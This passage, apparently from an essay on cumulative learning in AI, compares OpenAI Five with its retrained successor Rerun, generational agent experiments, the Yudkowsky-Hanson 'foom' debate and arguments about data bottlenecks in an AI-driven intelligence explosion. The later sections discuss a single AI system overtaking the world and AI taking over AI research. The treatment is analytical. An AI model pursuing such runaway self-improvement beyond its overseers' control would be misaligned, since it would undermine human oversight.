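| Training time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Training computation | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
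| Major changes during training | More than 20 | None |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

Rerun was still improving when the researchers stopped it, while the older lineage had levelled off at a lower skill. So copying the weights had preserved the program's skill through each change, but probably also some of its flaws. Surgery could rarely remove parts of the network, so leftovers from abandoned experiments stayed in it. A team member found by chance that setting 128 of these leftover numbers to zero made the program win about 55 percent of games against the version without that change. The researchers could not explain why, and they did not establish why the older lineage levelled off.

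Surgery was still useful while the project was changing, because training from scratch for two months after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months. Berner and colleagues also point out that they could not have run Rerun at the start, because they worked out its code, inputs and training settings only while developing OpenAI Five.

Rerun started without anything OpenAI Five had learned about playing Dota 2, but its engineers kept what they had learned about training a Dota 2 program. A human society that lost its teachers and books would lose both kinds of knowledge. In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues mention a related weakness called "scientific amnesia", in which a system's behaviour improves over successive research campaigns but the system accumulates no knowledge of method.

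The order of learning can matter too, because a successor given everything at once can get stuck where a gradual lineage did not. Rerun had access to an item called Divine Rapier from the beginning of training, and learning to use it made the agent worse. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the item, the agent kept improving. OpenAI Five encountered the item only late in training and did not have this problem.

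### Generations against one long lifetime

Rerun's success raises the question of whether a series of fresh learners can do better than one learner that trains for the same total time. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested this with small agents. Each new agent could watch the best agent from the previous generation but got no reward for copying it. The chance of seeing the predecessor fell steadily from 1 to 0, so the new agent had to manage alone by the end. The researchers counted this as accumulation if

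R_T(generation G, after watching generation G − 1) > R_GT(one agent learning alone)

R is the score and T is the length of one lifetime. With five generations, for example, the fifth agent must beat a lone agent that learned for five times as long.

In one task, agents had to work out a random sequence of digits by guessing each next digit. In another, they had to find goals on a small grid in the right order while seeing only the nine squares in front of them. In the third, they had to visit every city on a map by a short route, with some or all of the cities' positions hidden.

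In one version of the experiment, each generation trained from random weights. On the digit task, the agents needed only one handover to outperform a lone agent that had trained for five generations' worth of time. On the grid task, the line of agents also beat a lone agent with the same amount of training time. Cook and colleagues attribute this to primacy bias, in which a learner settles too early on what it learned first. A fresh learner can learn what is useful from its predecessor without inheriting the predecessor's fixed habits. This might also help explain why Rerun overtook OpenAI Five, although Rerun did not watch its predecessor play.

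In the other version, the weights stayed fixed and each agent kept what it learned in a temporary memory. Later generations again did better than lone learners. But on the city task, the lone agent trained for equally long lifetimes failed to learn, so the researchers compared the generations only with one trained for shorter lifetimes. The city result is therefore weaker evidence that generations do better than a lone learner with equal experience.

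Before these tests, the agents in this second version learned to watch others by training alongside an artificial expert. If the expert was too accurate, later generations accumulated less, probably because agents relied on it and explored too little. If the expert was too random, agents never learned to use what others did. High-fidelity copying can therefore slow progress when it replaces exploration.

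The experiments are good evidence that handovers can help, but the tasks were tiny and had exact scores. The researchers also picked the best of several agents in each generation. The formula counts only one agent's lifetime per generation, so some of the advantage may come from having more agents to choose from.

### Variety and selection

People get new ideas from different jobs, places, languages and personal histories, and they can combine ideas from fields that had little contact. A single lineage of models gets most of its variants from random choices and search within one policy, and reinforcement learning can make those variants more alike. Retraining from different random weights adds some variety. Four runs of AlphaZero ended with different preferences in the same chess opening.

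Several lineages that exchange results would resemble a collective brain more closely than a single lineage does, but too much exchange could remove the differences that make it useful. Cook and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Perez and others in which more opportunities to learn from each other reduced diversity in groups of similar agents. Partly separate lineages might preserve more of those differences.

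People select ideas slowly and often badly. They copy successful or admired individuals without knowing which habits caused the success, and doctors practised bloodletting for many centuries. But different groups judge ideas differently, so an error common in one group may not survive comparison with another group's ideas. A training loop selects far faster, but it applies a single rule, and if that rule is wrong, the whole lineage can learn the same mistake.

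### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's success after three days of self-play revived a dispute between the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about whether one AI system could improve fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Alignment Forum's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates the dispute to late 2008.

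As Yudkowsky recalls, Hanson thought progress depended mainly on accumulated knowledge of particular fields and on specialized parts made by many companies. Hanson also thought humans gained their advantage over chimpanzees from a one-time change that let humans accumulate culture. Yudkowsky gave more weight to the basic design of the mind or program.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program had discarded all human Go knowledge and played better as a result. A single laboratory had built it with a simple design, and Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to far beyond human play in about two years. He conceded that Go is a closed system, where a player can learn everything from the game itself, but noted that people had still needed centuries to learn it. If Hanson's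 side thought the real world was different because it held many facts that AI could not learn quickly, he wanted them to state that assumption and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that rapid progress in narrow fields was not new. Simple, general methods already let computers sort lists or fit a line to data far better than people can, and AlphaGo Zero added one more such method. He argued that most useful work needs complicated combinations of methods, so we can infer little from one success in Go about how quickly a single system could match a whole economy.

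The contrast between centuries and three days also understates how much experience AlphaGo Zero had, because the program played very fast. It played 4.9 million games in those three days. A community of 1,000 people who each play 100 games a year plays 50,000 games a year, since each game takes two players, and would need 98 years to play as many.

Developments since 2017 partly support both sides. The most general AI systems are language models, which first learn from enormous amounts of human text, so accumulated knowledge matters a great deal outside Go. But broadly similar networks learned about many fields at once, without a specialized part for each, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest.

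### Does learning from experience remove the ceiling?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks AI should rely much less on human knowledge. At a 2025 forum in Heidelberg, he said that giving AI this knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself (Physics World, 2025). He has since left DeepMind to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Learning from experience* (2026).

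In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data that can improve a strong model. They add that rewards based on human opinion usually limit a model too, because it can't learn a better strategy if the judge doesn't recognise it as better. Experience has no such fixed limit, since a stronger agent can reach new situations and learn from them.

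Their alternative is a "grounded" reward, which measures what an action does in the world. Someone who eats a cake can report how it tastes, which a judge who only reads the recipe has to guess. A health assistant might learn from heart rate and sleep data, and a program that designs materials might learn from measurements of their strength.

A fixed judge becomes less useful as the model it judges improves. But judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so human judgment limits a model less than human ability would.

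Having many grounded signals also helps less than it might, because a measure can improve without the thing it stands for improving. A drug can lower a person's resting heart rate without making them healthier, and a student can raise an exam score by memorizing likely questions. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust which signals count. This could correct such mistakes, but it also makes human judgment the final authority again. People would at least be judging results they had experienced, which is better than judging a plan in advance.

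Silver and Sutton describe AlphaZero's ability to improve with more computation and experience as "potentially unlimited", but the Hex and KataGo results show that improvement stops at perfect play and that self-play never exposes some errors. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that systems of this kind did not move from simulations with precise rewards to the open-ended real world. A system without the ceiling of human data could therefore still learn slowly, especially if each medical or engineering lesson took months to arrive.

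### Does a shortage of data stop progress?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a scenario where AI takes over AI research and improves software faster and faster. It argues that a shortage of data that is better than what human experts can provide would slow this process but not stop it.

Today developers can improve training data by paying experts to demonstrate their work or by turning existing software into practice tasks. Once models surpass the best experts, there is no better human work to copy. The models would have to produce better examples themselves, perhaps by using much more computation on each one, as AlphaGo Zero did when it searched before each move.

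The article also predicts a "paradigm tax". Current models learn about a technique such as the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of human explanations and programs that use it. A technique that AI had just invented would have no such material. New human ideas also start without it, but many people can help produce it. Physicists understand general relativity much better now than Einstein did in 1917 because others spent decades testing, explaining and applying it. A lineage of models would have to produce its own textbooks and exercises.

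Forethought argues that each new stage would face roughly the same handicap, so every step might take 50 percent longer, but progress would still accelerate. If three steps would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, they would take 18, 12 and 8 months with the handicap, and each step would still be a third shorter than the one before.

The conclusion depends heavily on the handicap staying the same. If it grew by half at every step, the same three steps would each take 18 months, and progress would not accelerate. The handicap might grow if new techniques depended on several earlier inventions that also had little training material. It might shrink if AI found ways to learn from fewer examples, which the article predicts. No experiment yet shows which is more likely.

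The article's author would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the process, though this is a personal estimate. The article also acknowledges that data shortages could significantly delay when AI can take over research, and that limited computation could prevent the acceleration, so its conclusion is narrower than its title suggests.

### How much of a society would AI need?

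In Go, a lineage needed no human players. Formal mathematics comes close, although AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, according to Silver and Sutton. In medicine or engineering, a lineage would begin with the written knowledge of a very large society and would still need new observations of the world.

AI may need far fewer separate learners than people do to accumulate knowledge. A human society has to teach every child from scratch, while a developer can put one model's discovery into thousands of copies at once. Those copies can divide up a large search, but they add few independent ideas.

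Several separate lineages would offer more variety, and once developers know how to train one, training several may not take much more compute than the first did. Five runs like Rerun would have taken about 750 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than the single run that produced OpenAI Five. But lineages that share the same code, data and rewards tend to share blind spots, so developers would have to vary all three as well as the random starting weights.
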